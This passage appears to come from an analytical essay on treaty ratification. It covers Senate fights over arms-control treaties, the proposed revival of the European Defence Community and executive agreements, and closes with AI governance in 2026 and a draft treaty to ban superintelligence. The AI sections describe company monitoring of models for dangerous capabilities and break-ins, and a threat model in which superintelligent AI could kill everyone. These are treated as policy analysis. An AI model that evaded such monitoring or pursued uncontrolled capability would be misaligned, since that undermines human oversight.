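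This fits the idea that a dove needs a credible endorser, since Clinton never found a leading Republican to endorse the test ban. But it doesn't show that he could have won one over with concessions. Negotiators had worked for months on the conditions for the chemical treaty, while the Senate rejected the test ban less than two weeks after the offer of a vote. Rejection also seemed less harmful than in 1997, because several of the other states whose ratification the test ban needed had not ratified it either, so no deadline threatened to leave the United States outside a working organisation.

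### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Obama needed at least nine Republican votes, and his administration went first to Kyl, whom other Republicans had more or less appointed to negotiate for them. Officials contacted him at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010.

Kyl wanted to modernise the American nuclear arsenal. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years for this, which he said was more than he would have preferred. After Republican gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion.

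Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept his funding offer in place and won the endorsement of Bob Corker of Tennessee who, like Kyl, was more conservative than the senator whose vote would decide the matter. Former Republican secretaries of state and a senior general also endorsed the treaty. On 22 December the Senate approved it by 71 to 26, six votes more than it needed, with thirteen Republicans voting yes. Public pressure had little to do with the result, since 83 per cent of Americans in a Pew survey that month had heard little or nothing about the treaty.

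The money probably mattered, though its effect is hard to measure. Some of the thirteen, such as Richard Lugar, had supported the treaty from early on and didn't need to be paid. Corker and Lamar Alexander, both of Tennessee, also had a local interest, because the plan included a new uranium plant at Oak Ridge in their state. This makes the signal in the model less clear, because other senators could see the price but couldn't easily tell how much of it was for national security and how much was for Tennessee.

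Obama's experience with Kyl also shows a risk of paying an endorser. The model assumes that the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all, but a President who has publicly promised money to one senator can hardly take it back while asking others for their votes. Even a President who brings a senator into the negotiations early, as Roosevelt did with Vandenberg, can't stop that senator from asking for more after the treaty is signed.

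### Payments inside and outside the treaty

A useful way to judge a concession is to ask whether the treaty would still work if every country made it. If all countries improved their defences against gas, the chemical weapons ban would work as well as before, perhaps better, since an attack would achieve less. If they all required warrants, inspections would be slower but mostly go ahead. But if every country kept its samples at home and let its leader refuse inspectors, challenge inspections would become voluntary, and the governments with something to hide would be the first to decline. By this standard, the conditions on samples and refusals did far more damage than all the other concessions combined, although they required no US government spending.

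The $85 billion passes the same test, because Russia could modernise its arsenal too, and both countries still had to stay under 1,550 warheads and admit each other's inspectors. Russia does not seem to have objected to the spending. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Wasil and colleagues report that Russia refused to resume them and suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. New START expired in February 2026 with no replacement, leaving both countries without a legal limit on their long-range nuclear weapons.

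The treaty ran for fifteen years, including one extension, but the new warhead plants promised in exchange for votes last for decades. Someone who wanted fewer nuclear weapons in the long run could reasonably regret the trade. But much of the American arsenal was ageing, and Obama accepted that it needed some modernisation, so only part of the $85 billion counts as a concession made to win ratification.

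Spending on weapons a treaty does not cover can also defeat its purpose if those weapons replace the ones it limits. SALT I, which the Senate approved almost unanimously, restricted the number of missiles but not the number of warheads each could carry. Nixon's administration did not pursue a ban on multiple warheads, partly because the military chiefs would not have supported one. Both superpowers then fitted several warheads to each missile, adding thousands of warheads to their arsenals while keeping to the agreed limits.

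## Fast drafting and slow ratification

Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974, two years after SALT I. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American and Soviet experts had spent only about a month on the details. Nixon resigned five weeks after signing it, and the Senate did not approve the treaty until September 1990.

A government can speed up drafting because it directs its own negotiators. After signature, the pace depends on legislatures, elections and the other signatories, which the government has much less control over.

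### Time to draft and time to vote

| Treaty | Drafting | Signature to vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 | 5 months | Under 5 months to the first vote | Refused |
| UN Charter, 1945 | 10 months | 32 days | Approved |
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | 9 months | 108 days | Approved |
| EDC, 1952 | 19 months | 27 months | Refused |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | 1 month | 16 years | Approved |
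| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Nearly 9 years | 51 months | Approved |

All the votes took place in the US Senate except the one on the EDC. The drafting times depend on the starting points chosen, which here are the opening of the Paris peace conference, the Dumbarton Oaks talks, the allied talks in Washington in July 1948, Pleven's announcement, the technical talks of June 1974 and an American draft of 1984.

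The UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty were approved quickly, unlike the EDC, but the Treaty of Versailles lost its first vote within five months, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was approved after a wait almost twice as long as the EDC's. Six well-known treaties can show that a long wait isn't always fatal, but they are too few to estimate how much each extra month reduces the chance of ratification. In Kelley and Pevehouse's much larger sample, the President and the Senate together took almost four years on average, so the EDC's 27 months would have been fairly quick in Washington.

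Weak support also causes delay. Governments hurry to hold votes they expect to win and put off the others, as Pinay did in 1952, so a long wait may only be a sign that a treaty already lacked support.

The six EDC countries are a better comparison because they all had the same text. *Getting Serious about European Defence Integration* (Fabbrini, Goulard and colleagues, 2025) dates the Bundestag's approval to almost ten months after signature, the Dutch approval to almost fourteen and Luxembourg's to more than twenty-two. A Constitutional Court case caused part of the German delay, and the court dismissed it twelve days before the Bundestag voted. Luxembourg took nearly as long as France to vote and still approved the treaty. Delay seems to endanger mainly treaties whose majority is doubtful from the start.

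### How delay loses votes

Legislators who accepted a treaty out of fear may change their minds when the fear passes. The EDC was directed against the Soviet Union, so better relations made it look less necessary. But better relations can help a treaty made with an adversary. They helped rescue the Threshold Test Ban Treaty with the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, whereas the invasion of Afghanistan had ruined SALT II.

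Elections can replace the leaders who signed a treaty before it is ratified. Alcide De Gasperi's government introduced the Italian ratification bill in December 1952, but Italy held an election the following June, and a new government had to introduce the bill again in April 1954. Parliamentary committees approved it, but the full Chamber had still not voted when France rejected the treaty. Italy also delayed on purpose, hoping to trade ratification for the disputed city of Trieste, according to *Reviving the 1952 European Defense Community* (Fabbrini, 2026). The test treaty went through four more presidencies after Nixon's. Gerald Ford sent it to the Senate in 1976, Carter preferred to negotiate a complete ban, Reagan demanded better verification, and George H. W. Bush finally got the Senate's approval.

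Delay also gives governments time to ask for a different text. The EDC's drafters had expected quick ratification. Under Article 132, if some states had not ratified within six months, the states that had ratified were to consult one another on what to do. Six months after signature, no parliament had approved the treaty. France then asked for protocols and, after four other parliaments had voted for the original text, for much larger changes.

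### How haste loses them

Experts spent a month on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and produced a clear limit but a poor way of checking it. The two governments were to exchange geological data and estimate the size of each other's explosions from distant seismometers. Such estimates depend on the rock around the test site, and the Reagan administration argued that they could be wrong by a factor of two, so a reading of 150 kilotons might mean 75 or 300. In June 1990 the two countries signed a new protocol that let each take measurements at the other's test sites. The Senate approved the treaty that September, 98 to 0.

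A government in a hurry is also tempted to leave out people who will have to defend the treaty later. Monnet's small circle produced the Pleven Plan in a few weeks, and the French Foreign Ministry, which had to turn it into policy, later worked against it. Wilson finished the League Covenant within months and had no senator in his delegation. The Senate voted on the UN Charter 32 days after it was signed, but much of the persuading had been done before the signing. Congress had passed its first resolutions on the subject in 1943, and Senators Connally and Vandenberg had been at the San Francisco conference.

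A treaty negotiated quickly can still be ratified if little in it is new. Nine governments negotiated the Paris Agreements in under eight weeks, and the French Assembly approved them about ten weeks later. The governments could work quickly because they copied the troop ceilings and most of the weapons definitions from the EDC treaty, and because Mendès France, who negotiated for France, also had to win the Assembly vote.

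### Ratifying the EDC seventy years late

The group ALCIDE wants France and Italy to ratify the EDC now and sees no legal obstacle in the seventy-year delay. Its director, Fabbrini, argues that Germany and the Benelux countries never withdrew their consent, although the Vienna Convention provides a procedure for doing so. He cites a European convention on returning minors to their home countries that took effect after 45 years, and a League of Nations protocol on statelessness that took 74. On his reading, two more ratifications would create a European army, while changing the EU treaties would require 27.

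His precedents show that age alone does not end a treaty, but Schütze's main objection is that the six states replaced this one. In *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), he relies on Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, under which a later treaty among the same parties ends an earlier one if they meant the later one to govern the same subject. He thinks the six states did this in 1954 with the Western European Union (WEU).

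Fabbrini and Mayer reply, in Verfassungsblog's *Why the European Defence Community Can Be Revived* (2026), that European governments say so when they abandon a treaty, as they did in 2007 with the failed European constitution but never did with the EDC. Their further reply with Niels Kirst, Verfassungsblog's *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (2026), describes the WEU as merely a revision of the 1948 alliance that left military matters to NATO, and so no substitute for a common army. This argument has some merit, but Schütze's is still stronger on this point, because Article 59 is concerned with what the states intended and the WEU's protocol on forces took its limits directly from the EDC's.

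He also objects that the EDC was to last fifty years and would have ended in 2004. This matters less if the fifty years run only from entry into force, as they did for the coal and steel treaty. The German constitution is a more serious problem. Germany repealed the clause that had allowed EDC membership in 1968, and Schütze adds in a rejoinder on Verfassungsblog that the Constitutional Court set strict limits on military integration in 2009. ALCIDE's jurists answer that a state cannot use its domestic law to escape a treaty. That is correct, but a German government that considered membership unconstitutional could still try to withdraw, so the plan needs Germany's present consent as well as its consent of 1953. Schütze also reads the EU treaties as assuming that national armies continue to exist, while his opponents read them as leaving the matter to the member states.

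The EDC treaty required a European licence for atomic weapons and counted more than 500 grams of nuclear fuel a year as weapons material. Neither side gives much weight to these clauses. Fabbrini writes, incorrectly, that the EDC never contemplated nuclear armament, and treats the French arsenal as a problem that arose later. French power stations now produce several tonnes of plutonium a year. If France ratified the text as it stands, the Commissariat could claim the right to license both its bombs and its electricity industry.

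Fabbrini accepts that the treaty also needs updating because its drafters knew nothing of cyberattacks or drones. But all six states must agree to any amendment, which is the difficulty Mendès France met in Brussels. The plan can work with two ratifications only if France and Italy accept the 1952 text, which no longer suits France.

The political conditions are more favourable than the legal ones. In Il Foglio's *Una proposta creativa per la difesa comune europea* (2026), Fabbrini says the worries of the early 1950s have returned: a Russian threat, an America losing interest in Europe and a rearming Germany. A deputy from the small party Italia Viva introduced a ratification bill in the Italian Chamber in April 2025, and the Senate has one too. By early 2026 Giorgia Meloni's government had said nothing about it. In France, the Gaullist right and much of the left dislike the EDC's link to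 NATO, and no bloc has a majority in the Assembly. ALCIDE's jurists suggest making a French general NATO's Supreme Commander, which might help with the Gaullists.

Manfred Weber, who leads the European People's Party, invoked the treaty in the European Parliament in September 2026. Adnkronos' *Weber rispolvera la “Ced”* reports that he argued a European army would be safer than a large German one that a far-right minister might someday control. Pleven reasoned the same way in 1950. But the measures Weber listed were joint command structures, a common arms market and European drones and satellites, all of which governments could agree on without reviving the old treaty.

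### Four years to a signed AI agreement

In 2023 a forecaster estimated that the United States, its allies and China would take about four years to sign an agreement on rules for training dangerous AI systems, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years. The count starts when officials and the public in the United States and China become so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures are politically possible, and it assumes that governments respond by trying to reach an agreement.

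The estimate began with five groups of past agreements.

| Group | Weight | Average years |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms agreements between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| IAEA safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| The same, but on security and proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

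The weighted average is 4.5 years. The forecaster shortened it a little, mainly because frightened governments should negotiate faster. As a starting point, 4.5 years is probably somewhat too high, because the forecast is about time to signature and the figure for the safeguards agreements runs to entry into force. The figures for the other four groups stop at signature. Without the safeguards agreements, the average falls to 3.3 years.

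The forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or governments would mostly be following it. Six months would be very fast for the US Senate to approve a treaty. Informal compliance is easier to imagine, since the United States and the Soviet Union both said in 1976 that they would respect the 150-kiloton limit, fourteen years before the Senate approved it. But governments are less likely to admit foreign inspectors under a treaty they haven't ratified, and the forecaster recognised that complicated verification could cause delay.

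### A threshold fixed at signature

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so over time a fixed threshold fails to cover models it was meant to cover. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed falls by a factor of roughly 3 to 6 each year, and stressed that this estimate is very uncertain.

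If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the threshold is too high by a factor of

$$g^{t}$$

Over a delay as long as the EDC's 27 months (2.25 years), the threshold would end up about 12 times too high at the slower rate (3^2.25) and about 56 times too high at the faster rate (6^2.25). Suppose negotiators had set it at 10^25 operations because models of that size worried them. By the time of the vote, a developer could build an equally capable model with between 1.8 × 10^23 and 8.4 × 10^23 operations, far below the limit.

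| Wait after signature | Too high at 3 times a year | Too high at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 32 days (UN Charter) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 108 days (North Atlantic Treaty) | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 27 months (EDC) | 12 | 56 |
| 51 months (Chemical Weapons Convention) | about 110 | about 2,000 |

The calculation assumes a steady rate and savings that apply equally to every kind of model, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. The leading companies would probably still exceed the old threshold, because they tend to use the savings to build more capable models. Models that only match the leading ones of two years earlier would fall below it, and by then many more developers can afford them. The treaty may still work if its purpose was to slow the leaders, but it has failed before taking effect if its purpose was to keep a particular dangerous ability under control.

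Treaty designers know about this problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes "a flexible structure that can adapt to ongoing research", but it is hard to decide who may make the changes. If every change needs ratification, legislatures keep control, but each new threshold becomes outdated while they consider it. A schedule written into the treaty avoids this delay without giving anyone new powers. For example, legislators could know in advance that the threshold will fall by a factor of three each year. But if it should fall by a factor of six each year, it will be almost five times too high after 27 months, and if progress slows, the rule will start to cover harmless models.

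A technical body that can lower the treaty's threshold by majority vote would keep up best with the technology. It would also be supranational, because it could bring a country's companies under the treaty against that country's wishes. The US Senate resisted such powers in 1957 and again in 1997, insisting that treaty amendments be submitted to it for approval.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure lies somewhere in between. A change to its lists of controlled chemicals takes effect if the Executive Council recommends it and no member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides, and two-thirds can adopt the change for everyone. Members added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury. The Senate accepted this procedure when it approved the convention, so a treaty can include a power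 to update technical lists and still win Senate approval. But adding a nerve agent that hardly anyone makes costs American companies nothing, whereas lowering a compute threshold by a factor of twelve could bring dozens of them under inspection.

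## Agreements made without a treaty vote

An American President who cannot get two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty can often make the agreement in another form. The United States has made well over 90 per cent of its international agreements since the Second World War without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. Most of these agreements cover routine matters such as military bases and postal services, but Presidents have also used them to limit nuclear weapons.

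### Three ways around the Senate

A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both houses, which can authorise it in advance or approve it afterwards. Trade agreements usually take this form. The Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 by 61 votes to 38, five short of the two-thirds a treaty would have needed. The House, which has no vote on treaties, had to approve it too. Opponents of an ordinary joint resolution can prolong the debate until 60 senators vote to end it, so this route may reduce the Senate votes a President needs by only seven, from 67 to 60.

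A sole executive agreement relies on the President's own constitutional powers, such as his command of the armed forces. In 1972, for example, the American and Soviet governments agreed on rules to keep their warships and aircraft from colliding at sea, and Congress did not vote on them.

Both kinds of executive agreement bind the United States in international law as firmly as a Senate treaty does. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as any written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever its title. A political commitment creates no legal obligation, so a government that breaks one risks only its reputation and whatever its partners do in return.

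| Form | Who must approve it | Binding in international law | How a later President can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | Yes | By giving notice under its exit clause |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house | Yes | By giving notice, though some lawyers think Congress must agree. Laws that carry it out stay in force until Congress repeals them |
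| Sole executive agreement | The President | Yes | By giving notice |
| Political commitment | The President or an official acting for him | No | At once |

The Paris climate agreement shows how unstable an agreement can be when it depends on the President alone. Barack Obama brought the United States into it in 2016 without a vote in Congress. Donald Trump withdrew the country in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump withdrew again in January 2026.

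### The limit on arms agreements

Arms agreements face an extra restriction, first enacted by Congress in 1961 and now section 2573 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. As published by Counsel Stack, a legal database, the section forbids any action under an Act of Congress that would "obligate" the country to cut or cap its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. The exceptions are treaties and limits that Congress authorises by further legislation. A President can therefore use a congressional-executive agreement for arms control, but probably not a sole executive agreement.

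The law doesn't define "armaments" or "militarily significant", which leaves much room for argument about AI. A binding cap on the number of autonomous drones would clearly need Congress's approval. A promise to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons might not, because American forces would give up nothing they now have. A compute threshold for private companies is harder to classify. It would limit an industry rather than the armed forces, but if the armed forces depended on that industry's models, opponents could reasonably call it a limit on armaments.

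A President could also argue that the phrase about action under an Act does not cover his constitutional powers. No court has settled the question. Making the pact non-binding is the safer way to avoid Congress, since a political commitment does not "obligate" anybody. The law thus gives a President with few allies in Congress a reason to choose the weakest form of agreement for the weapons that matter most.

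### SALT I and the joint resolution

Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union in Moscow in May 1972. He sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty to the Senate for a treaty vote because it was to last indefinitely. The Interim Agreement froze the two countries' offensive missile launchers for only five years, and he submitted it to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution.

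The freeze left the Soviet Union with roughly 2,350 launchers and the United States with about 1,700. The United States led in bombers and in fitting several warheads to a missile, but its lower launcher count looked bad. The Senate voted 56 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, to ask the President to accept no future treaty with lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. A simple majority can attach demands to a joint resolution, as it can to a treaty.

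SALT I shows that Congress can approve an arms limit without a two-thirds Senate vote. It is weaker evidence that approval by ordinary majorities can save an agreement that lacks two-thirds support, because the resolution passed both houses by far more than two-thirds. When the Senate approved several arms treaties in the 1990s, it declared that it intended to accept such limits in future only as treaties. The declarations do not repeal the exception in section 2573, but a President who used it today could expect resentment from senators whose votes he needed.

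The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, before the two governments had finished SALT II. Each announced separately that it would keep to the old limits if the other did. These statements were political commitments, and Congress did not vote on them. The United States continued this restraint until 1986, when Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions. The informal arrangement lasted nine years, compared with five for the binding agreement, presumably because both governments still found it useful.

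### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for fifteen years, reduce its stockpile and admit IAEA inspectors. The State Department told a congressman that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it.

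Congress had prepared for this in May 2015 by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which gave it 60 days to examine the deal. During that time, Obama could not lift the sanctions that Congress had imposed. The deal would then go ahead unless both houses passed a resolution against it, which Obama could veto. He therefore needed only 34 senators to sustain a veto, while a treaty would have needed 67 in favour.

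The Iran nuclear deal took effect even though majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution of disapproval, two fewer than they needed, so Obama did not have to use his veto. The House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal.

In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran in an open letter that the next President could revoke a deal that Congress had not approved. Trump withdrew from the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He restored American sanctions in two stages that year. Iran did not begin to exceed the limits until 2019, but by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

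Trump could end American participation in the deal by announcement, but the relief from UN sanctions was harder to undo. The Security Council had endorsed the deal in a resolution that lifted most of the UN's own sanctions. In 2020 Trump tried to use a procedure in that resolution to bring them back, but the other members refused to let him because he had left the deal. The sanctions stayed lifted until September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used the same procedure to restore them.

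### Do treaties last longer?

Presidents have withdrawn the United States from ratified treaties, so Senate approval might not have kept the country in the Iran nuclear deal, even if Obama could have won it.

| Agreement | Form | How long the United States kept to it | How its participation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | 30 years, to 2002 | George W. Bush left in order to build missile defences |
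| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Treaty | 31 years, to 2019 | Trump left, citing a banned Russian missile |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | Treaty | 19 years, to 2020 | Trump left, citing Russian limits on flights |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Joint resolution | 5 years, then 9 informally | Reagan dropped the limits |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | Under 3 years, to 2018 | Trump left |
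| Moscow–Washington hotline | Executive agreement | Since 1963 | It has not ended |

All three treaties allowed a party to leave on six months' notice, and each time the President gave notice without asking the Senate. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. When Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued him, and in 1979 the Supreme Court had the case dismissed without deciding who held the power. Congress later required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from Open Skies, but Trump's administration ignored the requirement and called it unconstitutional. In practice, a President can take the United States out of a treaty alone, although joining one requires the votes of 67 senators.

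The treaties in the table still lasted much longer than the Iran deal. In a larger sample, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko found in 2019 that Senate treaties were more durable than congressional-executive agreements. Some of the difference may come from selection, because an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate will accept usually has supporters in both parties, so a later President has less to gain by leaving it. If so, treaty status would not protect a divisive agreement, even if the Senate approved it.

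The hotline between Washington and Moscow suggests that an agreement's content can matter more than its form. It began as a crisis link after the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and Obama used it in 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference. It has never required either country to give up a weapon. Downs and colleagues would call it shallow, and its shallowness is probably one reason it has survived.

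A President who regrets a predecessor's withdrawal can revive a political commitment by announcement, as long as the partners agree, but may need a new Senate vote to rejoin a treaty. Biden criticised the departure from Open Skies and then decided in 2021 not to return. Congress can try to block withdrawal from a treaty in advance. A law of December 2023 forbids a President to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress, though nobody has tested it.

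### What governments chose for AI in 2026

None of the main American arrangements on AI in 2026 used a binding form.

| Arrangement | What the parties promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, September | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Nobody | No agreed penalty |
| US–China incident channel, September | To set up a line for communicating about AI incidents | Nobody | No agreed penalty |
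| Trump–Xi understanding, November | To keep humans involved in military decisions | Nobody | No agreed penalty |
| White House Accord, September | Four layers of company controls | An auditor each company hires, and a committee of its own board | No legal penalty |

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to open talks between their governments, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. They met in Washington in September, and a White House fact sheet announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit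 as ending without a formal AI agreement.

The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and it did not specify which incidents would justify a warning or what the warning should contain, as InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that both governments first need rules that make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in either country as a likely trigger.

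Without such rules, a government might fail to send a warning because no company had told it anything, or it might keep quiet on purpose, and the other side would have trouble telling which. This is much like Putnam's problem of involuntary defection, except that neither government has promised enough for anyone to say clearly that it defected.

American and Chinese officials last met for such talks in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, though neither side formally withdrew.

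In November the two governments made more statements than commitments. In a speech on the 10th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they were setting up the channel and that he expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). They also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline.

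Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, saying both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with it but much vaguer. The two governments will have no text to consult if they later disagree about what counts as a major operation, or whether a person who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds was "involved".

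A written, binding version could be worth more but would be harder to make. If it kept American forces from using autonomous weapons as planned, section 2573 would probably require a treaty or an Act of Congress. The spoken understanding avoids that requirement because it is not legally binding.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the Accord of 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, so it is not an international agreement. He called it "morally binding". In the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for break-ins to other computer systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator and to put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

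These promises are more detailed than anything Washington and Beijing agreed, and outside auditors could find problems that a company's own staff miss or play down. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single method of testing. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, which works fairly well because the law sets standards for the accounts and punishes false ones. But the AI companies are to write their own standards at regular meetings.

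Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* reports that the Accord gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might still face a case under ordinary consumer law for deceiving customers. The signatories accept that "it may make sense" to write the controls into law eventually, which would require majorities in both houses.

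The companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their board committees "will aim" to review compliance by the same January date. Deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a company that does nothing. But Beijing would learn little about the models from them, because no company has promised to share its auditor's findings with a foreign government, and no Chinese company signed the Accord.

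## Proposals for binding international control of AI

The commitments that Washington and Beijing made on AI in 2026 include no inspection powers. Researchers have drafted far stricter agreements, under which foreign inspectors would work inside data centres and other governments could sometimes decide what an American company may train. The one binding AI treaty that governments have adopted, a Council of Europe convention, has no such provisions.

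### A ban led by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has fifteen articles and a commentary. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could kill everyone. They want states to postpone it until somebody knows how to build it safely, which might take decades. Both in this version and in a conference version published under the same title in July 2026, they acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

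The main limits apply to the computation used in training. Companies could train models freely with up to 10^22 operations. They would need permission to use between 10^22 and 10^24, and could not go above 10^24 except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect would have to stay below 10^23. These limits are low, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new general-purpose one on the same scale.

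Inspectors can enforce a limit on computation only if they know where the chips are. The draft would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could therefore exceed the training limits only very slowly, unless they linked several such clusters together, which the draft also forbids.

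Private owners could keep large data centres, but they would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, get approval for the move, and accept monitoring of how the chips were used. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify how it used its chips, and the same would apply to a chip factory they could not monitor.

The research restrictions reach further into domestic life. To keep the limits on computation from becoming outdated, states would have to restrict research that greatly improved general-purpose AI, made AI chips more efficient, or let developers spread training across many small sites. States could not fund, teach or publish anything in the banned category. Each state would need an agency to punish offenders, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries. Scher and colleagues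 cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some information secret from the moment anybody produced it. They note that American courts have never settled whether such secrecy is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and they could add others later. The council would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections.

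The United States could veto a permanent tightening of the rules, but this would protect it less than it seems to, because training above 10^22 operations would already be forbidden without permission. An American company that wanted to use 10^23 operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both present at the site. The US government could not loosen the rules alone or make the Chinese inspector approve the training. The head of the technical body could also change a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but that change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

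Challenge inspections have the opposite weakness, because either Washington or Beijing could keep inspectors out of a suspected secret site at home. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless a large majority stops it, but their draft requires both governments to agree. Each would have to rely on its own satellites and spies, inspectors at declared sites, and whistleblowers, whom all parties would have to offer asylum or similar protection.

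All other countries would have much less say. Washington and Beijing could amend the agreement between themselves, and the amendment would bind countries such as France and India, which could only make suggestions. Even the permanent members of the UN Security Council cannot amend the UN Charter on their own, because an amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of all members. The draft is therefore intergovernmental in most respects for the two leading powers and strongly supranational for everyone else.

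Article XII may be the largest concession for any legislature. If a party had credible evidence that another state was developing superintelligence, it could as a last resort sabotage or bomb the data centres involved. The other parties would agree in advance not to treat a measured attack as aggression. The article applies to members as well as outsiders, so the US Senate would be accepting, in principle, a Chinese strike on an American data centre. The concession is more serious because the treaty defines any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

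Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that states would act in self-defence whatever a treaty provided, and that spelling out the conditions might prevent abuse. This is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but it is less reassuring to a legislator, who would have to give up the right to retaliate before knowing the circumstances.

A state could leave on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that several arms treaties use. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. To leave lawfully, a US President would have to dismantle much of an industry as well as give notice.

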